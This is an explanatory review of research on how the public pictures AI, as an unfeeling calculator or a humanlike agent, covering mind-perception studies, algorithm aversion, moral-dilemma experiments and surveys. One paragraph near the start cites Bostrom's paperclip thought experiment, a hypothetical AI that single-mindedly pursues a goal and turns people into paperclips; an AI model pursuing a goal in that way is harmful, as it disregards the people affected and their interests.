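# How the Public Pictures AI, as an Unfeeling Calculator or a Humanlike Agent, and How the Picture Affects Attitudes to Its Risks

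## What a mental model of AI is and how researchers measure one

Most people with an opinion about artificial intelligence have never studied it. They rely on a mental model, a simplified picture that a person uses to explain and predict how something behaves. For example, drivers who know nothing about engines still understand that a car needs fuel, so they expect trouble when the gauge reads empty. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study mental models of AI to learn what people have in mind when they use, trust or fear it.

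Two pictures of AI recur in research since 2015. In the calculator picture, AI reasons and pursues goals but feels nothing. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked nearly 12,000 Americans for a metaphor for AI, and one respondent likened it to a robot that "processes information but has no feelings". In the humanlike picture, AI has some of a person's inner life, such as feelings, wishes or intentions. Another respondent likened it to a child that is "happy to provide output and is proud of it". Both pictures are familiar from films. The killing machine in *The Terminator* (1984) feels neither pity nor fear, and the operating system in *Her* (2013) falls in love with its user.

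Psychologists call it anthropomorphism when people attribute human qualities to something that is not human. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, separate this from human-likeness, which is a feature of the machine, such as a face or a friendly voice. Anthropomorphism is an inference that a person draws from such features. The inference can also vary within one person. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, note that people hold generic and specific mental models at the same time, so someone may picture "AI" as a cold machine but ChatGPT as friendly.

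How people picture AI might affect how they judge its dangers. Researchers in AI safety, who work to prevent AI systems from doing harm, have long argued that a system could do great harm without feeling or malice, merely by pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. Someone who thinks danger requires hatred may dismiss this argument on the grounds that computers cannot hate, but that objection doesn't work for someone who pictures AI as a machine that relentlessly maximizes one quantity. This is a conjecture about psychology, however, and the calculator picture could just as well reassure people, since a machine that only calculates may seem to have no reason to do anything unasked.

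### Agency and experience

Both pictures concern what sort of mind AI has, if any. Psychologists describe them with tools from research on mind perception, which is how much thinking and feeling a person attributes to another being or a machine. The field's terms come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The study presented 13 characters on a website, including a five-month-old baby, a family dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, the respondent, and Kismet, a robot described as "sociable" that answers people with its gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. Each respondent picked one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and compared all 78 pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of it. Other respondents compared the characters on personal judgments, such as which one they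 liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys, mostly from white Americans who had followed links from psychology websites, so the sample does not represent any national public.

The researchers then averaged the answers to give every character a score on each of 18 capacities, and applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding measurements that rise and fall together. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy, formed one dimension, which they named experience, the perceived capacity to feel. The other seven, including self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought, formed agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act. God scored high on agency and low on experience. According to the summary by Banks and Li (2026) in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, the robot had moderate agency and low experience.

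On this map, people who picture AI as a calculator credit it with some agency but little experience, and people who picture it as humanlike credit it with a good deal of both. Jang and colleagues explain that the calculator picture comes easily because people build machines to compute and plan, so agency hardly clashes with the idea of a machine, but the capacity to feel does.

The dimensions also correlate most strongly with different moral judgments. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 (one rises in perfect step as the other falls) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (both rise in perfect step). Across the 13 characters, how much people thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. If the pattern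 carries over to AI, people who picture it as a calculator could blame a machine for what it does and still feel no qualms about switching it off.

Autonomy is the capacity to set one's own goals and act without direction, which is more than agency requires. For example, a chess program plans its moves but does not choose its own goal. Sentience is the capacity to have good and bad experiences, such as pleasure and suffering. It is narrower than experience in the 2007 sense, which also includes personality, pride and embarrassment.

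Later researchers have disputed the number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that having people compare many characters on a single capacity shows how they sort beings, but little about which capacities they think belong together. They instead had each respondent rate one being, at first either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The capacities fell into three groups, which the researchers called body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (pride, guilt, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, seeing, working toward a goal). When they reran the 2007 procedure, they got the original two dimensions, experience and agency, so the number of dimensions found depends partly on the method.

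Their finer division into mind, body and heart is useful for describing how people picture AI. In these terms, the calculator picture is mind without body or heart. Their data also show that the line between the calculator and humanlike pictures can be ambiguous, because "working toward a goal" was grouped with mind while "having intentions" was spread about evenly over all three groups. A respondent who says that AI has intentions may mean that it aims at a target or that it wants something.

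Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, instead found a single scale running from no mind to a highly developed one. Students in Sydney rated 40 or more entities, from a rock and Apple's assistant Siri to an adult human, and the scale accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variation. The four studies used only 11 capacities, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer list might change the result. Their finding is also closer to that of Gray and colleagues than it sounds, since experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the 2007 ratings and agency for 8. The number of dimensions may also vary by culture. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found agency and experience in American and Canadian samples but three dimensions in Fiji, where the extra one concerned social relationships.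 Researchers studying AI still usually use the terms agency and experience, with some reason, since a single scale cannot describe a machine that seems to think but not to feel.

### Warmth and competence

Another pair of scales, warmth and competence, comes from research on how people judge each other. Warmth is how kind someone's intentions seem, and competence is how able the person seems. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) argue in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people judge others this way because any social animal meeting another must work out whether it means well or ill and whether it can act on its intentions.

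People also judge software by its warmth and competence. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, asked 99 people to write a few sentences about systems such as Siri, Netflix's film recommender and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Without being prompted to discuss either trait, participants devoted about a tenth of their writing to warmth and slightly more to competence. In further studies, participants judged systems warmer when the systems' interests matched human ones, and more competent when the systems worked independently of human direction.

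Warmth is easy to confuse with experience, but a person can think that a navigation app is on the driver's side without thinking that it feels anything. In the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected, comparisons of AI to a library scored well on warmth, though hardly anyone thinks a library has feelings. Comparisons to a thief were humanlike but cold.

### Four ways to measure a picture

Much of this research uses rating scales. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people rate on a seven-point scale how far large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, possess each of 40 capacities. These included having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The researchers asked about particular capacities because people find it hard to report what they think AI fundamentally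 is. But the ratings capture only what people will say on reflection. Banks and Li cite evidence that people may see a mind in a machine while talking with it and deny, outside the conversation, that they believe it has one.

Pollsters often prefer a yes/no question, such as whether any existing AI has feelings. The results are easy to report and to compare between years, but they don't show how strongly people hold a belief, since someone with a faint suspicion and someone with a firm conviction may both say yes. Banks and Li used a looser version. After chatting with an AI companion, their participants could choose "warm, empathetic entity", "sophisticated program", both, or neither.

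Open answers let people use their own words. Cheng and colleagues asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like" and used a language model to turn thousands of replies into numbers. The model estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counted as humanlike. The weakness of this method is that the researcher has to interpret what the respondent left unsaid. One participant wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer", which praises its knowledge but implies nothing about an inner life.

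Researchers can also skip descriptions and ask people to choose between a human and a machine, such as a doctor or a program to read an X-ray. Choosing is closer than rating to what people do in ordinary life, but it reveals their picture of AI only indirectly. Someone who picks the doctor may think that programs are unfeeling or inaccurate, or may want a person to complain to if the reading is wrong.

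### Three things called risk attitudes

The phrase "attitudes to AI risk" can mean different things in different articles, and much apparent disagreement between studies comes from this. One meaning is distrust, the reluctance to rely on a system's answers or to adopt it at all. Another is perceived threat, meaning how far a person agrees that AI may harm them, their country or future generations. Pauketat and colleagues measure perceived threat by averaging a person's ratings of three statements, including "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

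The same researchers measure support for policies separately, using what they call the AI Caution index, the average of three survey items on banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. The index is narrower than its name suggests, since it does not cover slowing AI development in general or rules for ordinary chatbots. Two of the three items concern mixing humans with machines, so a high score may partly reflect unease about altering human bodies.

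The three attitudes need not go together. A person can consult a chatbot every day, expect AI to do serious damage within a generation, and oppose a ban because other countries would ignore it. So evidence that a humanlike voice makes people trust an assistant is not evidence about whether they think AI threatens society, let alone how they would vote.

### Surveys and experiments

If a survey finds that people who picture AI as humanlike also trust it more, the picture may cause the trust. But the trust may come first, if people who rely on a chatbot every day come to think of it as a friend. A third factor, such as age or loneliness, may also cause both. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the factors they measured, and a survey taken at one moment cannot establish whether the picture or the trust came first. Cheng and colleagues, whose survey found links between people's metaphors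 for AI and their trust in it, therefore warn against treating those links as causal.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. They assigned 470 American adults at random to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities than the other groups did. Random assignment made the groups alike on average in age, temperament and experience with chatbots, so a difference too large to be luck can be attributed to the video.

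Researchers often report the size of such a difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. If one group rates the threat from AI at 4.5 out of 7, the other rates it at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random person from the more worried group would outscore a random person from the other group only about 57 times in 100.

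Many of the experiments on AI are vignette experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different short descriptions and then answer the same questions. Pauketat and colleagues, for instance, invented an assistant named Corion and varied whether it was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The method gives clear evidence of cause and effect but is less realistic, since a paragraph about an imaginary product may change a person's picture of AI for only a few minutes. The description can also change beliefs that the researchers didn't intend to change. Readers who learned that Corion had feelings also judged it more autonomous, so if they then find AI more threatening, either belief could be the reason.

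## The view that people picture an unfeeling calculator

Hundreds of millions of people let software suggest their music, and more than a billion navigate with Google Maps. Yet consumers prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitate to use them for tasks that seem subjective (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022). The case that people picture AI as an unfeeling calculator starts from this uneven acceptance. Navigation doesn't require feeling, but medicine and matchmaking seem to require some sympathy with the people concerned. If people reject machines specifically where feeling seems to matter, they probably think machines don't feel.

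De Freitas and colleagues (2023) reviewed other researchers' studies in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* and sorted the sources of resistance to AI into five categories: opacity, emotionlessness, rigidity, autonomy and group membership. Nick Haslam, a psychologist on the team, explained the categories to general readers in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI* (2023). People have little idea how AI works, and they distrust what they find mysterious. They believe that it has no feelings and that it cannot learn or adjust to an individual. Its independence threatens their need for control. They are also biased against AI because it is not human, much as people value animals less for belonging to another species.

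Emotionlessness and rigidity belong to the calculator picture. The other three categories (being opaque, independent and not one of us) fit the humanlike picture at least as well, since they also describe a scheming robot. So the list supports the claim that many people picture a calculator, but not the claim that this picture explains all resistance to AI.

People may decline to use AI for tasks that seem to require emotion, such as writing music or giving dating advice, because they assume that a system without feelings will do worse than a human. Haslam thinks this assumption is often wrong, because AI can already detect emotion in faces and write poetry. If the assumption does cause the resistance, making the machine seem more feeling or the task seem less emotional should weaken it.

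### Tasks that seem to need a human

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) compared objective tasks, which seem to depend on measurable facts, with subjective ones, which seem to depend on intuition or taste. Across four online experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000, people trusted and relied on algorithms less when a task seemed subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary for marketers, Castelo and colleagues give a reason close to the calculator picture, which is that people think humans and machines share logic and rationality, but not emotion.

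People can be led to see a task as more or less subjective. According to Boston University's summary of the paper, the researchers ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only mentioned the algorithm, while the other added that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. More people clicked on the second. Clicking on an advertisement is a small commitment, but people do it in ordinary life. The result makes sense if people picture algorithms as good with numbers and the second advertisement presented dating as a matter of numbers. Castelo and colleagues also found that making algorithms seem more humanlike in their emotions led people to use them more for subjective tasks.

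The same reluctance appears in medicine, but for a somewhat different reason. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) compared human and automated providers of equal competence in experiments with real and hypothetical choices. Consumers were less likely to use the automated care and would pay less for it. Differences in performance also influenced them less when the provider was a machine.

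The researchers trace this to what they call uniqueness neglect, the worry that AI will overlook whatever is peculiar to one patient. In variations on the basic experiment, resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalized, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. The change of patient is the most telling variation, because people who thought the machine incompetent in general would presumably not want it to treat others either. They seem to fear that a machine will treat them as an average case when they see themselves as different.

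A patient may accept that a machine has no feelings and object only that it applies one formula to everybody. The calculator picture therefore combines coldness with rigidity, which don't have to occur together. A machine could feel nothing and still tailor a treatment to one person's genes and medical history.

### Decisions about life and liberty

Moral decisions are a harder test, because people tend to think that deciding well about someone's life requires caring about it. Kurt Gray, who helped identify the dimensions of agency and experience, ran nine studies on the question with Yochanan Bigman. They recruited Americans and Canadians for *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs.

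In one study, about 240 people read that parole decisions depend on factors such as a convict's remorse, criminal history and the emotional testimony of victims. Half then read that a panel of legal and mental health experts and community representatives would decide, and half that a government supercomputer named CompNet would. Rated from 1 to 5 for acceptability, the panel averaged 3.42 and CompNet 1.80. The difference was a Cohen's d of 1.61, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Although the description of CompNet did not mention emotion, participants rated its capacity to feel at 1.20 out of 5, barely above the minimum, and its capacity to think and plan at 2.73.

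Those two ratings seem to confirm that people picture an unfeeling calculator, but it is less clear that they object to the lack of feeling. Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups is accounted for by a third factor that the researchers measured. CompNet's lower rating for thinking accounted for about half of the gap in acceptability, and its lower rating for feeling accounted for about a tenth. Neither rating accounted for the remaining two fifths. Feeling mattered more in some of the other studies, but participants in three of those were told that the machine was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have suggested the idea to them.

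The surgery studies allow a cleaner comparison. A child named Jason has injured his spinal cord and will probably be paralyzed. An operation could cure him but has a 5 percent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. In one version, Jason recovers, and the researchers mentioned no one's emotions. People still found the decision less acceptable when HealthComp made it (2.71, against 3.43 for the doctor). The mediation analysis for this version found a significant role for perceived ability to think and none for perceived ability to feel. People seem to object partly because they picture HealthComp as a calculator with a limited ability to think.

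Mediation analysis cannot settle the question, because people who dislike the idea of a computer surgeon may rate its mind lower for that reason. Bigman and Gray ran a better test by changing the machine's apparent feelings. They had 240 people listen to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in an expressionless voice and described itself as devoid of emotions, or spoke expressively and described itself as able to have them. Listeners rated the expressive version higher for feeling (1.95 against 1.14), but only slightly higher for acceptability (2.43 against 2.29, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Bigman and Gray suggest that a computer with emotions may be unnerving, which would cancel any benefit. The recording may also have changed listeners' perceptions too little, since they still rated HealthComp near the bottom of the scale for feeling.

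People were more willing to accept a machine that only advised. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp.

### Expecting AI to count lives

The experiments described so far concern what people will accept from a machine. Other researchers have studied how people think a machine would reason, usually with sacrifice dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. Philosophers call the sacrifice the utilitarian choice, because utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best total consequences. On the opposing, deontological view, some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would have the best total consequences.

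In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared people's moral judgments of robots and humans in two online experiments with 316 people. Participants expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed a robot more than a human for failing to do it. They generally thought a human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed a human more for making it than for doing nothing.

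*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) found the same asymmetry in three studies where one death would save four people. People judged humanlike robots more as they judged humans, and more strongly expected mechanical-looking robots to sacrifice one person to save four, so the expectation depends on how people picture the robot. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found parallel blame judgments in Japan, so the pattern is not limited to Americans.

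"Expect" could mean either "demand" or "predict" here, though. Blaming a robot for inaction shows what people demand of it, but the calculator picture is a belief about how AI works. Zhang, Chen and Xu (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and moral dilemmas*, come closer to measuring that belief. Across four studies with 804 participants, people thought AI more likely than a human to make the utilitarian choice, both in impersonal dilemmas, in which the harm happens at a distance, and in difficult personal ones.

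In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) showed people some choices and asked which came from a machine, the reverse of naming a machine and asking what it would choose. In this study, 377 British participants read about James, who works in a company of seven. A masked man has planted explosives in the building and started the countdown. He will cancel the explosion if James kills one colleague at random. James cannot alert the authorities or attack the man.

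Someone who only counts lives would easily conclude that James should kill one colleague. If he refuses, the explosion kills his six colleagues and perhaps James too. If he agrees, only one colleague dies, who would have died in the explosion anyway, so agreeing saves at least five lives. Someone who believes that one must never kill an innocent person would conclude that James should refuse, however many colleagues would die.

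The researchers then altered the story in two ways. In one variant James became Julie, which leaves every total as it was. In the other, the company was much larger, and one killing would save about 1,000 people. Participants saw what four advisers recommended in all three versions:

- one always recommended the killing
- one always rejected it
- one rejected it to save 5 people but recommended it to save 1,000
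- one recommended it only when Julie would do the killing.

The researchers then told participants that at least one of the advisers was an AI and asked which was most likely to be one. Of the participants, 48.5 percent picked the adviser who always recommended the killing, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The adviser who always rejected it was most often picked as the human, by 38.2 percent.

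An earlier version of the experiment, with 189 people, did not include an adviser who always recommended the sacrifice. Participants were most likely to think the AI was the erratic adviser, who changed its answer over an irrelevant detail. They thought the adviser who always rejected the killing was most likely to be human, which is surprising if people see computers as sticklers for rules. It seems that people who picture a calculator expect an AI to add up benefits and harms, and when no adviser does so, they choose the one that appears to be malfunctioning. Still, about half of the participants in the larger study did not choose the utilitarian as the AI, so this expectation is common but far from universal.

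This affects trust because people are wary of advisers who decide by adding up benefits and harms. In the study with James, participants most trusted the adviser who always rejected the killing and least trusted the erratic one. In another of the four studies, with 1,030 participants, Myers and Everett found that recommending harm to one person to help others reduced trust in a human adviser more than in an AI, after adjusting for whether participants agreed with the advice. A human who recommends smothering a baby to save people hiding in a cellar reveals something alarming about their character, but people may learn less about an AI from the same recommendation because they expected it.

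Two findings limit how far one can take the idea of AI as a calculator that counts lives. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked 182 people about a self-driving car that must either sacrifice its one passenger or kill ten pedestrians. Sacrificing the passenger seemed more moral to 76 percent of them, but they expected future cars to be less utilitarian than they should be. This is probably because people pictured the company as well as the machine, and a company wants to sell cars to passengers. In a further study, participants agreed that cars that minimize deaths were the most moral, but preferred a car that protects its occupants for themselves.

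The other limit concerns the design of the dilemmas. In the usual dilemma, the utilitarian option is to act and the alternative is to do nothing, so people who blame a robot for letting four people die may simply want it to act, regardless of how many lives that saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 people, removed the option of doing nothing. A robot had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who were to blame for it. Participants judged the robot more favorably when it rescued the innocent victim, so they did not want it to consider only the number of lives saved. But this is again a finding about what people want from a robot, and they could still expect it to consider only the number.

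### The comfort of a machine without feelings

A calculator has no favorites or moods, and it does not gossip. Haslam notes that people seeking medication for a sexually transmitted disease prefer an AI tool because it seems less judgmental than a human, and that giving the tool a face and a name could backfire in this setting.

Communication researchers call the general form of this reassurance the machine heuristic. It is a mental shortcut in which people assume that something done by a machine must be objective, secure and unbiased, without examining the particular machine. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-question scale to measure how strongly a person relies on this shortcut. They also identified six groups of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. De Freitas and colleagues count rigidity as a barrier,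 but it could also be reassuring. An applicant who fears favoritism might be glad of a rigid examiner, even though a patient with an unusual illness does not want a rigid doctor.

How reassuring people find the shortcut depends partly on how much they trust other people. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) studied content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove from a website, and found that users who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive toward machines in this role. People who suspect human moderators of pursuing their own politics may prefer a moderator without opinions.

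In Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. They moved further toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. This preference for algorithmic advice was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

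This may be compatible with Castelo and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent contradiction, because participants had to produce a number on every task, even the highly subjective one of predicting romantic attraction. People who think of AI as a calculator could reasonably consult it for a figure about love and still not want it to choose their partner. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two teams used different tasks and measures.

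The machine heuristic may also be having less effect on whether people judge humans and machines differently. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found that the heuristic still shapes people's perceptions, but that people who notice whether a source is human or AI do not consistently favor either one. If so, older experiments that rely on reactions to the word "algorithm" or "computer" may overstate how strongly people would react now.

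### Doubts about feeling or doubts about skill

People may pick a human doctor only because they think the machine is bad at medicine. That was a reasonable belief in 2018 or 2019, when researchers ran many of these experiments, because few people had seen a computer diagnose anything. The same objection applies to any study that doesn't tell participants how well the machine performs. In the parole study, participants knew only that CompNet did calculations and made estimates and decisions for government agencies, so they could have rejected it because they thought it would be bad at predicting who would commit another crime.

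Stating the outcome, as in the surgery that cures Jason, helps less than it seems to, because it shows only that the machine was right once. A person can be glad that Jason walked and still believe that the doctor would do better over a hundred such cases. Myers and Everett found some evidence of this thinking in their studies of moral advice. People who agreed with an AI adviser's recommendation were less likely to expect to agree with it next time than people who agreed with a human adviser, as if they thought the AI's good advice was a fluke.

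Giving both parties the same track record is more effective. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75 percent, only 7 percent chose HealthComp, so people still preferred the human when stated skill was equal. But 72 percent chose HealthComp when its success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was 75 percent.

The second result counts against the view that people cannot stand a machine making moral decisions, since most participants accepted one when its success rate was 20 points higher than the doctor's. Yet 28 percent kept the doctor, and unless they disbelieved the figures, skill can't explain their choice. The machine's advantage also had to be obvious. In a further study, each participant read about only one decision-maker, along with the average doctor's success rate of 75 percent. Raising HealthComp's own rate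 from 75 to 95 percent then made no reliable difference to how acceptable people found it.

The same argument arose over the medical experiments. Pezzo and Beckstead reanalyzed the data and pointed out that people preferred a human provider to an AI only when the two had equal records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. In their account, people weigh their dislike of a machine together with its cost and performance, so a good enough machine can overcome it. The two sides therefore disagree more about emphasis than about facts.

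Equal records rule out the belief that the machine is worse on average, but a patient can still believe it is worse for them, which is what uniqueness neglect amounts to. Even with equal records, patients may also prefer the doctor for a reason that involves neither coldness nor rigidity. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, argue from five experiments with 2,699 participants in total that people resist medical AI because it seems a black box while a doctor's reasoning seems clear. But patients understand their doctor's decisions less well than they suppose. On this account, people could prefer the doctor without any opinion on whether the machine feels.

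To show that a belief about a machine's feelings drives the choice, researchers have to change that belief and see whether the choice changes too. The two attempts described above had different results. Castelo and colleagues got people to use algorithms more by making them seem emotionally humanlike, but making HealthComp expressive did not increase acceptance of it in Bigman and Gray's study. The stakes may explain the difference, since a bad medical decision can be fatal, unlike bad dating advice. Even the successful attempt does not fully answer the objection. De Freitas and colleagues describe people doubting a machine's skill because they think it has no feelings, so an algorithm that seems to have feelings will also seem more able.

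Doubts about AI's skill cannot explain the results of studies in which people predict what an AI would choose, because someone who picks out the always-utilitarian adviser as the AI is not rating its ability. These studies are therefore better evidence for the calculator picture than a preference for human doctors, however widespread. They directly support only the half of the picture about reasoning. A person can expect AI to reason by totals because programmers would build it that way, without having considered whether it feels.

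## The view that people picture a humanlike agent

Most evidence that people picture AI as a calculator comes from asking them to reflect on a machine, for instance on whether it should operate on a child or what it would recommend. The case that they picture a humanlike agent starts from their behavior toward machines, which can differ considerably from their answers to such questions. It also draws on the robot stories people grew up with and, since 2023, on surveys in which most respondents would not rule out that ChatGPT is conscious.

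### Politeness to a computer

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that computers are social actors, meaning that people apply to them the social rules they use with other people. They described this as an automatic reaction that does not require believing that computers are human (Heyselaar, 2023, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*). On this theory, the brain has no separate response for a machine that gives praise or takes turns in a conversation, because for nearly all of human evolution only people did these things.

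Their best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually judge an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer is the one asking for their opinion. To see whether the same holds for a computer, Nass and colleagues had Stanford students study 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer and then take a 12-question test. The computer displayed a score of eight correct answers to every student, along with praise for its own teaching. Students then rated the computer's performance, either on that computer or on an identical one in the next room.

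Those who used the same computer rated it 5.6 on the researchers' index of favorable opinion, while those who went next door rated it 4.5. The program had no voice or face, never used the word "I", and did not mention emotions. In similar experiments that followed, people preferred computers that displayed flattering messages and cooperated more with a computer on their own color team, according to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on animated software helpers. *Talking body*, a study of software with voices and bodies, reports that people also applied gender stereotypes to computers.

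Later work limited the theory. In 2022, Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment as closely as possible with 132 people, compared with 20 in the original comparison. Both groups rated the computer 5.7. Heyselaar attributes the original result to novelty, since the students in that experiment used computers mainly for e-mail and word processing and had never met one that behaved socially. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume that two computers share data, and so may have been polite on both. The original result may also have been partly luck, because with ten people per group only a very large difference stands out from chance.

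If novelty is the explanation, people may eventually stop being polite to chatbots too. For now, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will hold for chatbots, because they are still new and send richer social signals than a desktop computer can. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes two other revisions to the theory. A machine must give enough social signals for people to treat it as more than a channel for information, and people who spend a lot of time with such machines may develop separate habits for them, such as giving a voice assistant one-word orders they would never give a waiter.

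Even where the theory holds, politeness is weak evidence that people picture a humanlike agent, because they can be polite out of habit. But people who deny that a machine has a mind may still use a mental model of an agent to predict what it will do. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that thinking of ChatGPT as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals is a good way to predict its answers. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems lack them, especially when the systems use language and respond to what users say. In practice these users rely on a picture of an agent, even if they would deny it in a poll.

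### Robots in films and in the news

Stories about humanlike machines are much older than chatbots. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. They asked respondents who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. Of these, 42 percent gave a plausible definition involving computers that think, learn or decide, and 25 percent (156 people) mentioned robots.

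A robot need not be humanlike (a welding arm in a car factory is also a robot), and the survey did not ask whether the robots people had in mind could feel. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who longs for his mother's love, was named most often, with six mentions. *The Terminator* got two. Cave and colleagues caution that these numbers are too small to support conclusions.

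The survey also presented eight scenarios, four hopeful and four frightening. Uprising, the one closest to a robot rebellion, read "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44 percent had heard the idea before, 45 percent were concerned about it, and 30 percent thought it likely to come true.

Respondents saw only the sentence, which mentions neither rebellion nor a wish for power, and not the label, which suggests a machine that rebels. Computers could become more powerful than people simply because companies and governments keep handing them decisions. So the survey shows that nearly half of respondents worried about machines becoming more powerful than people, but it doesn't show that they pictured machines that want power. More respondents, 51 percent in each case, worried about two less dramatic scenarios. In one, people rely too much on machines,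 which replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships. In the other, people come to prefer AI's company to each other's.

Another scenario described a friendly humanlike AI, "the perfect friend, there to listen whenever we need". Only 16 percent had heard of this idea, and 18 percent thought it likely. Before chatbots, people in the UK were much more familiar with the idea of powerful computers than with the idea of an AI friend.

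Two earlier British surveys offer similar evidence, though both can be interpreted in other ways. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a British Science Association survey in which 36 percent thought AI threatens humanity's long-term survival and 46 percent opposed programming robots or AI with a personality. People who oppose this apparently think machines can be given a personality, but they may also assume that machines have none until someone programs one in.

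*Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that the other survey, for the Royal Society, found Britons more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than in predictive policing or medical diagnosis. A machine that moves around the house may be scarier because it resembles a living thing. But a car can run someone over, which is a good reason to fear it even without picturing a mind inside.

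### Encounters with a machine that seemed to have a mind

Surveys about AI in general may mostly reflect what people have seen in films. Shank and Gott (2019), in *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked Americans on Mechanical Turk to describe an encounter with AI that they, a relative or a friend had had, or that they had witnessed. In each of two surveys in 2018, participants chose one of four prompts. One survey's prompts concerned thinking and control, such as an AI that seemed to plan or to act on its memory. The other survey's prompts concerned feeling and human resemblance.

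After removing answers that did not fit the instructions, the researchers had 266 accounts, collected more than four years before ChatGPT's release. The accounts involved technologies such as customer service systems, game characters, smart assistants and robots. Fifty people described an AI that someone mistook for a human, another 21 described one that seemed to express its own desires or beliefs, and 14 described one that seemed to experience pain, pleasure or distress.

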